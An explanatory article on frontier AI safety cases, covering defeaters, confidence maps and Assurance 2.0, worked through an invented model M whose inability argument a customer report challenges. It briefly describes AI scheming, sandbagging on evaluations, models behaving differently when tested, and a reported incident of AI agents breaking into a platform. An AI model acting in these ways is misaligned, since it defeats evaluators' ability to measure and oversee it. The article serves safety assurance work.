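# Conflicting evidence and open defeaters in AI safety cases

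## What a combined AI safety case claims and what counts against it

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The developer usually writes it before a major decision such as a release. A reviewer inside or outside the company checks it, and then a board or regulator decides. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the practice in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Other dangerous industries followed, several after disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

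Safety cases for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models) have drawn serious interest since 2024. Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include them in their safety frameworks, which are company policies for managing severe risks from their models, and the UK's AI Security Institute has a research agenda on them. Feakins and colleagues, who write from the perspective of traditional safety engineering, think AI developers have adopted the term more than the practice. They say AI developers tend to write the case late, to justify a release, while engineers in other fields start it with the first design decisions and maintain it until the system is retired.

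Both camps treat a system as unsafe until someone gives a convincing argument that it is safe, a presumption that *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) states plainly. If new evidence invalidates part of that argument, the developer is left with the position that nobody has shown the system to be safe, which is weaker than the position that it is probably safe.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

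A common notation divides a safety case into claims, evidence and arguments. Claims are statements about the system, its users or its surroundings. Evidence is any data, such as test scores or audit records. Arguments are the inferences that link evidence to claims, and lower claims to higher ones. Together they form a tree with a single top claim, which is the statement the case is meant to establish.

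*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) works through an example on cyber misuse. The top claim in the example is that deploying the AI system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. This is split into the claims that the system would not help attackers carry out conventional cyberattacks, even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of novel ones. A lower-level claim, with details invented for illustration, is that the developer can detect a new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. A successful test of the emergency shutdown procedure partly supports this claim.

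A successful test shows that the procedure worked on the day of the test. Concluding that it will work in an emergency requires the further assumption that the test resembled a real one, and Barrett, Fox and colleagues include that assumption in the tree as a separate claim. The upper steps of a safety case can come close to strict deduction, in which true premises guarantee the conclusion, but the lowest steps, which support claims with measurements, cannot. They always rely on some assumption connecting what the testers measured to what the developer wants to claim, and a good case states that assumption where a reviewer can see it.

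### Four ways to argue that a system is safe

In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) sort the arguments available to an AI developer into four types, which they explain by asking why a robber will not steal a diamond.

- Inability: the system cannot cause the harm in any realistic setting, even with every restriction removed. (The robber is an infant.)
- Control: the system cannot cause the harm given the measures around it, such as monitoring. (The robber is in jail.)
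- Trustworthiness: the system could cause the harm but reliably behaves as intended. (The robber does not steal.)
- Deference: a credible AI adviser judges that the system is safe. (The head of the security service vouches for the diamond.)

Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely on these arguments in roughly that order as models grow stronger. Inability is the most convenient argument because it requires no assumptions about safeguards or motives, but it stops holding as models become more useful. A system able to automate half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous abilities. The leading models are now close to the point where inability arguments fail. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) cite the 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing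 platform Hugging Face, and conclude that inability arguments will likely stop being viable for the most capable systems.

Developers have two reasons to combine arguments. First, none of the sixteen specific arguments that Clymer and colleagues rate gets full marks for practicality, strength and scalability together, and some can bring the risk low enough only when combined with others. Second, a combined case may survive the failure of one argument. An inability argument, for example, may fail within months because somebody has built better scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and memory. The top claim may still hold if the developer has separately shown that safeguards would stop misuse. Each separate line of argument for the same claim is called an argument leg.

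The 2026 paper by Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues shows how a second argument can protect a safety case if the first one fails. They drafted a case for a fictional robotics company that wants to use an AI coding agent built on Google's Gemini 2.5. The draft reuses an inability argument published by Google DeepMind and adds the company's own controls. They then listed eighteen objections, and note that many would defeat the inability argument alone but are less serious for the combined case. One is that a model might recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour, which they rate as highly severe for the inability argument but not applicable to the controls.

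The same draft counts the inability argument as a source of added confidence but elsewhere describes it as flawed. The drafters recognised this inconsistency and planned to remove the argument. They also listed an open, highly severe concern that the controls might share a failure mode, in which case there would be fewer independent layers of protection than there appear to be.

The same evidence can also strengthen one of the legs that the top claim rests on and weaken another, even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose a monitoring log records the safeguards blocking a working attack that the model had written. This supports a control leg because the safeguards stopped the attack, but it seriously weakens an inability leg because it shows that the model can write working attacks.

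### What counts against a case

Whoever writes a safety case starts from the conclusion and looks for support, which invites confirmation bias. Hawkins (2025), in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*, cites the official review of the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. The review found that its safety case was full of errors and "virtually worthless as a safety tool". Hawkins proposes that developers be made to look for challenges at every level of the argument while writing it, instead of leaving them to a reviewer at the end.

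Such a challenge is usually called a defeater, which is a stated reason to doubt a claim, a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning. The word comes from philosophy. Most everyday reasoning is defeasible, meaning that good premises make a conclusion reasonable but further information can still undermine it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* credits the basic distinction among defeaters to John L. Pollock, who developed it in a series of works from 1967 on.

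Pollock's *Defeasible Reasoning*, a later chapter with the same title, explains the distinction between rebutting and undercutting defeaters with an example about swans. Having seen many white swans, you conclude that all swans are white. Then Herbert, an ornithologist, tells you that some are not. This is a rebutting defeater, a reason to think the conclusion false. Simon, whom you trust, then tells you that Herbert is incompetent. This is an undercutting defeater. You still believe that Herbert said some swans are not white, but you no longer have reason to treat his saying so as evidence that it is true. Simon has given you no new reason to think that all swans are white, but he has reinstated your original conclusion by defeating the objection to it.

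Pollock recognised only these two kinds. Safety engineers generally work with a third, the undermining defeater, which attacks the evidence. *Eliminative Induction* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2013) proposes measuring confidence by the doubts one has eliminated. It illustrates all three kinds with the argument that Tweety can fly because Tweety is a bird. If Tweety is a penguin, that rebuts the conclusion. If Tweety is a young bird of a flying species, the premise is true but the conclusion is uncertain, so the inference is undercut. If Tweety is a bat, the premise is false, so the evidence is undermined.

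Google DeepMind's published inability argument provides a real AI example of each kind. DeepMind argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a scheming model would need stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and a working awareness of its own situation, and that tests had found neither. An outside team examined the argument over three months and published its findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026).

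The team's rebutting defeater challenged DeepMind's premise that humans under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. DeepMind had inferred from this that an AI under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to cause such harm. As a counterexample, the team cited the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one faulty update crashed about 8.5 million Windows machines. No stealth was involved. An ordinary change went through a privileged channel, and the usual checks failed.

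One example of an undermining defeater is the reviewers' point that DeepMind had not ruled out sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test. If the model was sandbagging, its low scores do not reliably measure what it can do.

The undercutting defeater applies even if the scores are genuine. The tested model may have lacked tools, memory and accumulated context that it would have in actual use, and these might add the missing ability. Its failure on the tests would then not show that it will be unable to do the same thing in deployment.

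The boundaries between types of defeater are less sharp than the names suggest, because the label depends on which part of the case the defeater targets. For example, Barrett, Fox and colleagues raise the defeater that staff would not follow the emergency shutdown procedure under pressure. This rebuts the assumption that the test was realistic, but it undercuts the step from "the test succeeded" to "the procedure will work". The labels are useful mostly for showing the developer what kind of answer is needed. Better tests may resolve a doubt about the old tests, but they do much less to answer someone who has seen the model engage in the behaviour in question.

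### Model M

In this invented example, a developer wants to release a model, M, and writes a safety case whose top claim is that deploying M poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Readers who doubt that anyone could still make an inability argument for a leading model may picture M as a smaller one, since the logic is the same. The case has two legs.

Leg A is an inability argument, based on 300 failed attempts by testers to get M to carry out the dangerous cyber task. Leg B is a control argument that even if M could do the task, its safeguards would stop anyone from misusing it. The developer's testers used the same elicitation methods to test the safeguards as they used for leg A. Elicitation is the prompting, tools and training that testers use to try to bring out a model's full ability.

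The developer then begins a limited release. Three weeks in, a customer reports that M has done what the tests indicated it could not do. The customer is a security company the developer has vetted, and the developer relaxes the safeguards for such companies so that they can do legitimate defensive work.

The report appears to contradict leg A. It is not direct evidence against leg B, because the full safeguards were not switched on for this customer and so did not fail, but it may still weaken leg B because the two legs share elicitation methods. An inability argument assumes that elicitation brings out what a model can do, and Clymer and colleagues list several ways it can fall short. For example, the model might manage the task by a strategy that the testers' training examples never showed it. If the methods fell short for M, then the people who tested the safeguards were probably also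 attacking with less than M's full capability, and the safeguards may have passed against weaker attacks than real misusers would make.

The customer's report can be challenged, just as Herbert was. The customer might have supplied the decisive step without noticing, or mistaken a partial success for a full one. The customer might also have given M tools that the testers never tried. That would explain the discrepancy, but the report would still count against the safety case, because other customers can attach tools too.

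The customer's report may count for more than a tally of one success against 300 failures suggests. Clymer and colleagues point out that a developer can show that a model has an ability by demonstrating it, whereas a failed test leaves open the possibility that the model has the ability and the testers did not elicit it. However, the developer ran the 300 attempts under known conditions, while the report so far rests on one customer's word.

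The other question is whether the report should block the conclusion until somebody answers it. In the method of Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby (2024), *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0*, a defeater that nobody has fully investigated leaves the part of the case it challenges unsupported. The top claim is then unsupported too, unless someone explicitly accepts the doubt as a small enough risk. DeepMind was less strict with its own case, listing defeaters that it considered important but holding that the argument would stand for the near future anyway. Barrett's review team objected that DeepMind had neither quantified the remaining risks nor explained why they were acceptable.

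Answering one question does not settle the other. M's developer could think the customer is probably mistaken and still hold that nobody should rely on the top claim until someone has checked. It could also think the customer is probably right but still argue that leg B is enough to carry on.

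## Writing contrary evidence down as a defeater

M's developer first has to write the customer's report into the safety case in a form that somebody can answer. One method is eliminative argumentation, in which the analyst lists the reasons to doubt a claim and tries to show that each one is false. The claim deserves more confidence as the analyst eliminates more doubts.

### From Bacon to safety engineering

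Graydon (2016), in the NASA paper *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation*, traces the idea to the scientific method that Francis Bacon published in 1620. Bacon thought little of generalising from a list of favourable instances. He held that an investigator of heat, for example, should list cases where heat occurs, such as the sun's rays, then list similar cases where it does not, and use the second list to rule out explanations. On this view, a theory gains support each time it survives a new kind of circumstance, and a single counterexample overturns it.

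In the twentieth century the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen turned this into a grading system. One of his examples is von Frisch's research on whether bees can tell colours apart, in which von Frisch put sugar on blue card and watched whether bees came back to it. The bees might have been following the card's shape or smell, so he varied those as well. Cohen proposed putting such tests in a fixed order, starting with the factor most likely to overturn a theory of that kind. Each later test also varies everything the earlier ones varied. A theory that passes the first three of five tests gets the grade 3|5, read as "three out of five". Repeating the third test may expose a mistake in the earlier result, but it cannot raise the grade, because the circumstances are the same. Similarly, another 300 attempts on M with the same prompts and tools would not show what M can do with different ones.

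*Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, 2012) brought Cohen's grading into safety engineering, replacing his tests with defeaters. If an analyst has identified n defeaters and eliminated i of them, confidence in the claim is i|n. The paper calls this a Baconian probability, but it does not measure how likely the claim is to be true. A grade of 0|n means that nobody has eliminated any defeaters yet, not that the claim is false.

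Goodenough and colleagues compare Baconian grades with probabilities on a program with four blocks of code, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of containing a blatant error. Before any testing, the probability that the program has no such error is about 0.996. One successful run through three of the blocks raises it only to 0.999, while the Baconian grade goes from 0|4 to 3|4. They think the grade better explains why the test was worth running. That seems right, but someone deciding whether to release the program also needs to know that errors were unlikely to begin with, which the grade leaves out. Their remedy is to put the probability into the claim ("the system is safe with 99.99% probability") and then list doubts about that claim.

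### How to build a confidence map

A confidence map is a diagram of the claim, the doubts about it and the answers to them. Goodenough and colleagues illustrate it with a medical device and the claim that the markings on its keypad are unambiguous. The analyst works downwards from the claim:

1. Ask what would show the claim to be false. Experts might find ambiguous markings, or users might make errors because of them. These are rebutting defeaters, and each begins with "Unless".
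2. Give evidence against each one. A design review found no ambiguities, and the usage logs show no errors.
3. Ask what could be wrong with the evidence. The experts may have reviewed an old design, or the logs may be inaccurate. These are undermining defeaters, which begin with "But".
4. Write out the inference rule that leads from the evidence to the claim, such as "if a review reveals no ambiguities, the markings are unambiguous".
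5. Ask when the rule would fail. It fails if the review was badly done. The corresponding rule for the logs fails if there were too few trials, or if the users or the conditions were untypical. These are undercutting defeaters, and they also begin with "Unless".
6. Answer these doubts in the same way, and mark where each branch ends.

Evidence counts in this method only by eliminating a particular doubt. A successful test that answers no doubt on the map adds nothing.

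An analyst could keep raising doubts indefinitely, so the map needs terminators, marks that show where the analyst stopped and why. In the keypad example, a shaded circle means that no further doubt seems credible. Later versions distinguish more reasons for stopping. Graydon describes one mark for a rule that is true by definition and another, "assumed OK", for a point where raising more doubts seems unproductive. In *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023) mark doubts that the analyst accepts without further argument as residual, and evidence that does not exist yet as unavailable. Reviewers should check "assumed OK" marks most carefully, because only the analyst's judgement supports them.

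The keypad map ends in six doubts. The analysts have eliminated four but have not yet shown that the users and conditions in the trials were typical, so confidence in the claim is 4|6. The two rebutting defeaters at the top do not count separately, because the more specific doubts below have replaced them.

### The customer's report on the map

Before the release, a small map for leg A might have looked like this:

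- **Claim:** M cannot carry out the dangerous cyber task.
  - **Rebutting defeater:** Unless M succeeds when testers try to make it do the task.
    - **Evidence:** 300 attempts, with elicitation that brought out M's full ability, all failed.
      - **Undermining defeater (version):** But the testers used a different version of M. *Eliminated by the version records.*
      - **Undermining defeater (elicitation):** But the elicitation did not bring out M's full ability. *Eliminated by an expert's check of the methods.*
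    - **Inference rule:** If M fails all 300 attempts, it cannot do the task.
      - **Undercutting defeater (rarity):** Unless M succeeds too rarely for 300 attempts to reveal it. *Accepted as residual doubt.*

The developer has eliminated two of the three doubts at the ends of the branches, so confidence is 2|3 when the customer's report arrives.

Suppose the developer enters it as a rebutting defeater, attached directly to the claim: "Unless M has carried out the task for a customer." To refute it, somebody has to examine the customer's session and show that M did not really do the task. More failed tests cannot show this. If the report turns out to be correct, the developer has to change M, narrow the claim or give up leg A.

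The developer could instead use the report to reopen the elicitation doubt, treating it as a reason to distrust the tests. Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, calls this "uneliminating" a defeater and lists it as one way to respond to counter-evidence (evidence that contradicts a claim). The developer would then need to test again with the customer's prompts and tools, and perhaps with new testers. Checking the customer's story would not be enough, because even a mistaken customer may have used a tool that the testers never tried.

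Answering one defeater does not necessarily answer the other. If M fails every new attempt with the customer's tools, the doubt about elicitation becomes much weaker, but the customer may still have seen a rare success. A session log showing that the customer supplied the decisive step would refute the rebutting defeater, but the testers may still have failed to elicit M's full capability.

A developer that wants to release its system will probably prefer the undermining wording, because it lets the developer respond with more tests, which it controls, without asking whether the claim is false. It is safer to enter both this wording and one that says the claim is false. Neither has to be exact at first. Bloomfield and colleagues let an analyst attach a vague doubt, such as "I think there is something wrong here", and make it more specific after looking into it. Until then the doubt counts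 as open, which also affects the claims above it in the argument.

The evidence that the method improves safety cases comes mostly from people who use it. BlackBerry QNX, which makes an operating system for safety-critical equipment, used it for a 2018 certification and found that it made the safety case "more honest". Diemert (2026), in *Confidence in Dynamic Assurance Cases*, recalls at least one high-risk infrastructure project where doubts raised using the method delayed deployment. These accounts make it plausible that the method turns up real problems, but neither compares it with another way of reviewing the same case.

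### Why the count is a poor score

The customer's report changes the count differently depending on how it is worded, even though M is the same in each case. Entering it as a new rebutting defeater changes the count from 2|3 to 2|4. Entering it as a reason to reopen the elicitation doubt changes the count to 1|3 instead, and entering it as both gives 1|4.

Goodenough and colleagues noticed the same problem in their program example. The single test eliminates three of four doubts if the analyst lists one doubt per block of code, but only one of two if the doubts are listed per path through the program. One doubt remains either way. They therefore advise against comparing these grades across arguments and recommend looking at the doubts that remain.

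Graydon's objection is more basic. Cohen's grades are ordinal, meaning that they rank theories but don't measure how far apart they are. The step from 1|5 to 2|5 may be much larger than the step from 3|5 to 4|5, so adding or averaging grades makes no sense. Even the ranking depends on conditions that the safety engineers dropped. Cohen's tests apply to one class of theories, come in a fixed order and include all the earlier tests. A grade of 4|5 therefore shows which tests a theory passed, including every test passed by a theory at 3|5. In a safety case, a count of four out of six doubts eliminated doesn't show which two remain.

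Some defeaters matter much more than others. Graydon gives the example of a claim about software that rests on a test report. One defeater is that the testers ran the wrong version. Another is that random memory errors corrupted the report while somebody was typing it. Both are possible, but the second is almost absurdly unlikely, and a count of defeaters treats them as equal. An argument can therefore score higher than another even though its support is weaker.

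The score also rises whenever somebody adds a trivial doubt and eliminates it. M's developer could take the map at 1|4, add sixteen trivial doubts like the memory-error one, eliminate them all in an afternoon and report 17|20. The customer's report, the elicitation doubt and the rarity doubt would still be open. Graydon describes a later proposal by Duan and colleagues that builds this flaw into the mathematics. It converts the counts into a probability distribution in which 8 out of 10 represents more confidence than 4 out of 5.

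Goodenough and colleagues replied, in work that Graydon quotes, that developers would not list minor doubts to raise their score. Graydon answers that two honest analysts can still divide the same doubt into different numbers of defeaters. The count might be useful anyway if most defeaters in practice were about equally important, but Graydon found no study showing this. Graydon recommends at least renaming the measure so that nobody confuses it with Cohen's.

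The number of open defeaters is a better guide, since padding does not change it. But a developer can still lower it by merging three open doubts into one vague one. The most useful product of the map is the list of open doubts, with enough detail for a reader to judge how serious each one is.

### What to record about each defeater

A single line on a map has little room for that detail. Gohar, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *Defeater Cards*, propose a standard form. They reviewed 46 papers on defeaters and on neighbouring kinds of documentation, and drew from them sixteen things that a record should contain. A card starts with an identifier, type, version, date and status (for example open, mitigated or residual), followed by six questions. For the customer's report, M's developer might fill it in like this:

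| Question | Entry for the customer's report |
|---|---|
| What does it challenge, and where did it come from? | Leg A's claim that M cannot do the task; a vetted security company reported a success three weeks into the limited release |
| Why does it matter? | If true, the claim is false. This assumes that the customer did not supply the decisive step. Leg B may be weaker too, because it relies on the same elicitation methods |
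| Who assessed it? | The people involved and their expertise, and any automated tools they used |
| When does it arise? | After release; nobody yet knows how often |
| Where does it apply? | To M with relaxed safeguards and whatever tools the customer attached |
| How will the developer respond? | Examine the session, repeat the task with the same tools, and record what doubt remains |

In one of Gohar and colleagues' examples, a drone combines several sensors to detect nearby aircraft, and its safety case assumed that this made detection more reliable. The card, which is still marked as open, records that badly calibrated sensors can reinforce each other's errors. It also records that the drone was late to take evasive action on two of eight test flights, that the proposed fix does not suit every airframe, and that some risk of missing an aircraft remains.

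The "why" entry is the main protection against trivial defeaters, because whoever fills in the card is asked to state how severe each doubt is and why they included or dismissed it. Gohar and colleagues do not think this is enough. They warn of "defeater hacking", in which a developer leaves out or misclassifies serious doubts and includes minor ones to make the case look robust. A card can help a reviewer see that a listed doubt is trivial, but not find doubts that were left out. The researchers filled in the example cards themselves and have not yet studied how other people use them.

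### Language models as finders of defeaters

Finding the missing doubts takes time and imagination, and the people who wrote the case are badly placed to do it. An outside reviewer can help, and perhaps a language model can too. In *CoDefeater*, Gohar and Lutz (2024) tested whether GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, could find defeaters in two safety cases. One, with 61 claims and 103 known defeaters, covered the system that protects CERN's Large Hadron Collider from its own particle beams. The other, with 6 claims and 20 known defeaters, covered a drone's battery. The researchers gave the model one claim at a time, with no other information about the system, and asked for all the defeaters it could find. Two of the researchers then compared its answers with the known defeaters.

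In both cases the model fully matched more than half of the known defeaters, partly matched more than a third, and missed fewer than 15%. When prompted for more doubts about the battery, it produced five reasonable ones that the human analysts had overlooked, including bird attacks on the drone, which do happen. It also produced some far-fetched ones, such as doubts about the budget.

The defeaters that GPT-3.5 missed are more worrying for a case like M's. It struggled with those that questioned an unstated assumption. For example, one claim about the collider relied on monitoring a signal of a certain frequency, and the human analysts, unlike GPT-3.5, asked whether that was the right signal to monitor. The elicitation doubt about M is of the same kind, because the claim that M cannot do something rests on an unstated assumption that the testers tried hard enough to get M to do it. Current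 models are far more capable than GPT-3.5 and would probably find more defeaters, but this result cannot show whether they still miss this kind.

In *AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025), reviewers assessed 171 defeaters written by a model, and eight practitioners used a tool that suggests such defeaters while working on safety cases. The practitioners adopted about 32% of the suggestions. About 52% of the suggestions were concrete about what was wrong, where and why, and only about 5% were beyond repair. The practitioners and the model each found defeaters that the other had missed, which supports using the model alongside people.

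Viger argues that using language models to suggest defeaters is relatively safe, because a mistaken defeater creates false doubt rather than the false confidence that a mistaken argument for safety would create. This is true of each suggestion on its own, but a long list can still create false confidence if people assume the search was complete, or if the developer cites the number of easy doubts it has eliminated.

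People also have to judge which suggestions are good, and they disagree. *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner, 2026) analyses the scores that two reviewers gave Viger's defeaters. Each reviewer rated the "what", "where" and "why" of a defeater from 0 to 2. Their agreement, measured by kappa, ranged from −0.024 to 0.442, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Gohar and Lutz had reported a kappa of 0.81, but their reviewers had the easier task of checking whether a suggestion matched a known defeater.

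Rohlinger and colleagues then trained a program to do the rating. It scored an average of 0.84 on a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1. However, they trained it on defeaters that the two reviewers had agreed about, so the score is weaker evidence of how well it would rate disputed ones. More consistent ratings would save reviewers time, but a highly rated defeater might still not matter to the system's safety.

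## Tracing which claims an open defeater blocks

M's developer has recorded the customer's report as a defeater attached to leg A. It now has to work out which other claims the defeater affects, including leg B and the top claim. Assurance 2.0, a method for building and checking safety cases, has explicit rules for this. Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) introduced the method for engineered systems in general, and Barrett and colleagues applied it to their cyber misuse example.

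The method requires a finished case to be indefeasible, meaning so well justified that no credible new information would change the judgement. Some doubts always remain, but the developer must know about each one and have made a conscious decision about it.

### The rules of Assurance 2.0

Bloomfield and colleagues set out the rules in full and illustrate them with a newly installed electric light. The top claim is that the light works. Its three subclaims are that the bulb, the switch and the wiring are in order. A side claim, that nothing else could stop the light from working, justifies the step from the subclaims to the top claim.

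At the bottom of the tree, each piece of evidence supports two claims. The lower claim states what the evidence is, such as "M failed all 300 attempts". The claim above it states what the evidence means, such as "M cannot carry out the dangerous cyber task".

Every claim is true, false or unsupported. "Unsupported" means that the case has not settled the matter, either because the argument is incomplete or because somebody has challenged it. A defeater is a claim too, so it also has one of these values. The analyst starts at the bottom of the tree and works upwards:

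| Kind of claim | Value |
|---|---|
| An assumption that the developer has marked and justified | True |
| A claim with nothing beneath it, including a defeater that nobody has investigated | Unsupported |
| A defeater that somebody has explicitly accepted as a residual doubt | False |
| A claim that a separate case supports | Its value in that case, or unsupported if it has none |
| A claim about what the evidence is | True if the evidence is present, otherwise unsupported |
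| A claim about what the evidence means | True if the evidence strongly favours it, unsupported if the evidence is neutral, false if the evidence strongly contradicts it. Also unsupported if the claim below it or a side claim is not true |
| Any other parent claim | True if all its subclaims and any side claim are true, otherwise unsupported |
| A parent claim that needs only one of its subclaims | True if at least one subclaim and any side claim are true, otherwise unsupported |
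| A claim with an ordinary defeater attached | Unsupported, unless the defeater is false and so has no effect |
| A claim with an exact defeater attached | The opposite of the defeater's value, or unsupported if the defeater is unsupported |

The rule for ordinary defeaters accounts for most blocked claims. Under this rule, a defeater that is true or uninvestigated makes the claim it affects unsupported, however much other evidence supports it. If the defeater points at a piece of evidence or a step of reasoning, the affected claim is the one directly above. The parent of the affected claim then lacks a true subclaim, so it also becomes unsupported, and so on up to the top claim.

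A defeater is active until someone refutes or accepts it. A case is open while it contains an active defeater or an unsupported claim, and closed otherwise. M's case was closed before the customer's report because the developer had accepted the doubt that M might succeed too rarely for 300 attempts to reveal it. Under the rules, that doubt counts as false, although nobody has refuted it.

An analyst interprets evidence by comparing how probable it would be if the claim were true and if it were false. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a test oracle, which judges whether a system has passed its tests. Engineers validated the oracle on the previous version of the system, and the requirements have since changed a little. The validation did not cover the changed requirements, so the claim that the oracle is sound for the new version is unsupported.

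The rules treat each step of reasoning as sound until somebody attaches a defeater to it. This is a major limitation, because a bad argument that nobody has challenged is evaluated as true.

Bloomfield and colleagues also acknowledge that one could argue that doubt should spread downwards too, because a flaw near the top of a case may mean that everything below it supports the wrong claim. They think no calculation can settle which part needs repair, and they use the rules mainly to direct people's attention.

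These rules are mechanical enough for software to apply. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) describes how to translate a case into a logic program. A solver then tries to prove the top claim and gives a readable explanation if it fails. People still have to judge whether a defeater bears on the claim it points to.

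### Why a false subclaim does not make its parent false

In an example from Murugesan and colleagues, a teenager wants a lift to a football game from Tim, a college student, and the teenager's father is checking the case that Tim is a safe driver. One subclaim is that Tim has never had an accident, but a testimonial praising his driving also mentions a minor incident that never reached the official records. If this counter-evidence is strong enough, the subclaim is false.

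When the father learns that Tim's record is not clean, the claim that Tim is a safe driver becomes unsupported under the rules. The case argued that Tim is safe if he has a clean record and several other things are true, so the father has lost a reason to think Tim is safe but has not learned that he is unsafe. Concluding that Tim is unsafe would be a mistake logicians call denying the antecedent, which is inferring from "if A, then B" that if A is false, B must be false too.

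The same holds for M. M poses no risk of doing the dangerous task for an attacker if it cannot do the task, and even if it can, the risk may be acceptable because the safeguards work.

As an exception, a false subclaim does make the parent claim false if the parent is true only when all its subclaims are. The software does not interpret the wording of claims, so it cannot recognise such cases, and the analyst has to restructure the argument with an exact defeater.

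Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025) propose a different rule in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic to assess confidence*. If a side claim is false or uncertain, the parent claim is uncertain, because nobody knows whether the reasoning holds. If the side claim is true, the parent takes the subclaims' combined value, which can be false.

The distinction is sensible, since a flawed justification is a different problem from a failed subclaim. But the rule could give the wrong result in M's case. If leg A were false and the side claim true, the rule would make the top claim false even if the safeguards were perfect. The rule is safe only if the side claim establishes that the parent is true when all its subclaims are true and false when any of them is false.

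### Exact and exploratory defeaters

Most defeaters are exploratory (the ordinary kind in the table). They record a doubt about some part of the case and need not contradict it precisely. If a doubt such as "I think there's something missing here" turns out to be right, the claim it points to becomes unsupported but may still be true.

An exact defeater is the precise negation of the claim or defeater it points to, and it is a step in the argument itself. For example, instead of arguing directly that a light works, an electrician can attach the exact defeater "the light is faulty" and then try to refute every way it could be faulty. This is how eliminative argumentation fits into Assurance 2.0.

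Bloomfield and colleagues use both kinds in a longer version of the example. Somebody attaches an exploratory defeater to the side claim, pointing out that the bulb, switch or wiring may work now but soon fail. The bulb turns out to be a long-life LED, and an exact defeater stating this refutes the worry that it will wear out. But nobody has looked into the switch or the wiring, so the exploratory defeater remains unsupported and still blocks the top claim. They suggest extending the main argument to cover future failures.

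The software relies on the user to label which defeaters are exact, and in M's case a wrong label would be dangerous. "M has carried out the task for a customer" is not the exact negation of "M cannot carry out the task", because M might be able to do the task without ever having done it for a customer. If the developer labels it exact anyway and then shows that the customer was mistaken, the defeater becomes false and the rules make "M cannot carry out the task" true. The software also ignores any other argument beneath a claim that has an exact defeater, so it would accept that M cannot do the task because one customer was mistaken, without considering the 300 tests.

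### Model M's case, worked twice

The report is an exploratory defeater pointing at leg A. The table below gives each claim's value before the report arrives, while nobody has investigated it, and after the developer confirms it.

| Claim | Before the report | Report uninvestigated | Report sustained |
|---|---|---|---|
| M failed all 300 attempts | True | True | True |
| Defeater: M has carried out the task for a customer | Not yet raised | Unsupported | True |
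| Leg A: M cannot carry out the task | True | Unsupported | Unsupported |
| Leg B: the safeguards would stop misuse | True | True | True |
| Top claim: deploying M poses no unacceptable cyber risk | True | Unsupported | Unsupported |

Until someone investigates the report, the defeater has nothing beneath it, so it is unsupported. This makes leg A unsupported, even though the 300 failures are still on record. The top claim needs both legs, so it becomes unsupported too. Bloomfield and colleagues require both legs even when a developer offers them as alternatives, because otherwise the developer could complete one and neglect the other.

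Now suppose the developer examines the session and confirms that M did the task unaided. The defeater becomes true, but nothing above it changes. Leg A is still unsupported, although any reader would now call it false. To record that, the developer could attach the exact defeater "M can carry out the task", or repeat the task as a formal test of leg A and enter M's success as counter-evidence. Either would make leg A false, but the top claim would still be unsupported.

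An unsupported defeater therefore blocks the top claim just as much as a true one. The two cases differ only in the defeater's own value, which also determines what the developer should do next. If the defeater is unsupported, somebody needs to investigate it. If it is true, the developer has to revise the main argument, and perhaps M as well. A board that sees only the top claim's status cannot tell whether M has shown a dangerous ability or nobody has opened the session log yet, so it should also ask for the status of each active defeater.

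Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the meaning of "unsupported" depends on the wording of the top claim. If the claim is "the system is safe", unsupported means that the question needs more work. If it is "the argument establishes that the system is safe", unsupported amounts to false. The second reading suits the board's release decision better, given the presumption that a system is unsafe until someone shows otherwise.

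The first defeater left leg B untouched, but the customer's report also casts doubt on the elicitation, which both legs depend on. If the developer enters this doubt as a second defeater, its effect depends on how the developer drew the tree. Assurance 2.0 allows cross-links, so one claim can support several others. If the claim "the elicitation brought out M's full ability" appears once, with links to both legs, the new defeater makes both unsupported. If the developer wrote the claim separately under each leg and attached the defeater only to the copy under leg A, leg B remains true. Shared assumptions should therefore appear only once in the tree.

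The developer also cannot cancel one uninvestigated doubt with another. Suppose an engineer attaches a defeater to the customer's report, saying that this customer has misreported results before. Until somebody investigates the new defeater, the report stays unsupported and leg A stays blocked. Even proof that the customer is unreliable would not unblock it, because a true exploratory defeater makes its target unsupported, not false. Bloomfield and colleagues describe a well-supported defeater as refuting the defeater it targets, but under their propagation rules only an exact defeater can do this. This is strict but reasonable, since an unreliable customer may still be right about M.

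### Leaving it to expert judgement

Many safety engineers draw their cases in the Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). Version 3 added a "dialectic extension", a set of symbols for challenges to an argument. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *Goal Structuring Notation Standard Changes from Version 2 to Version 3* (2021) links the extension to Haddon-Cave, who led the Nimrod review and criticized bias in safety cases. A dashed arrow runs from a challenge to its target, and a cross marks anything the challenge has defeated.

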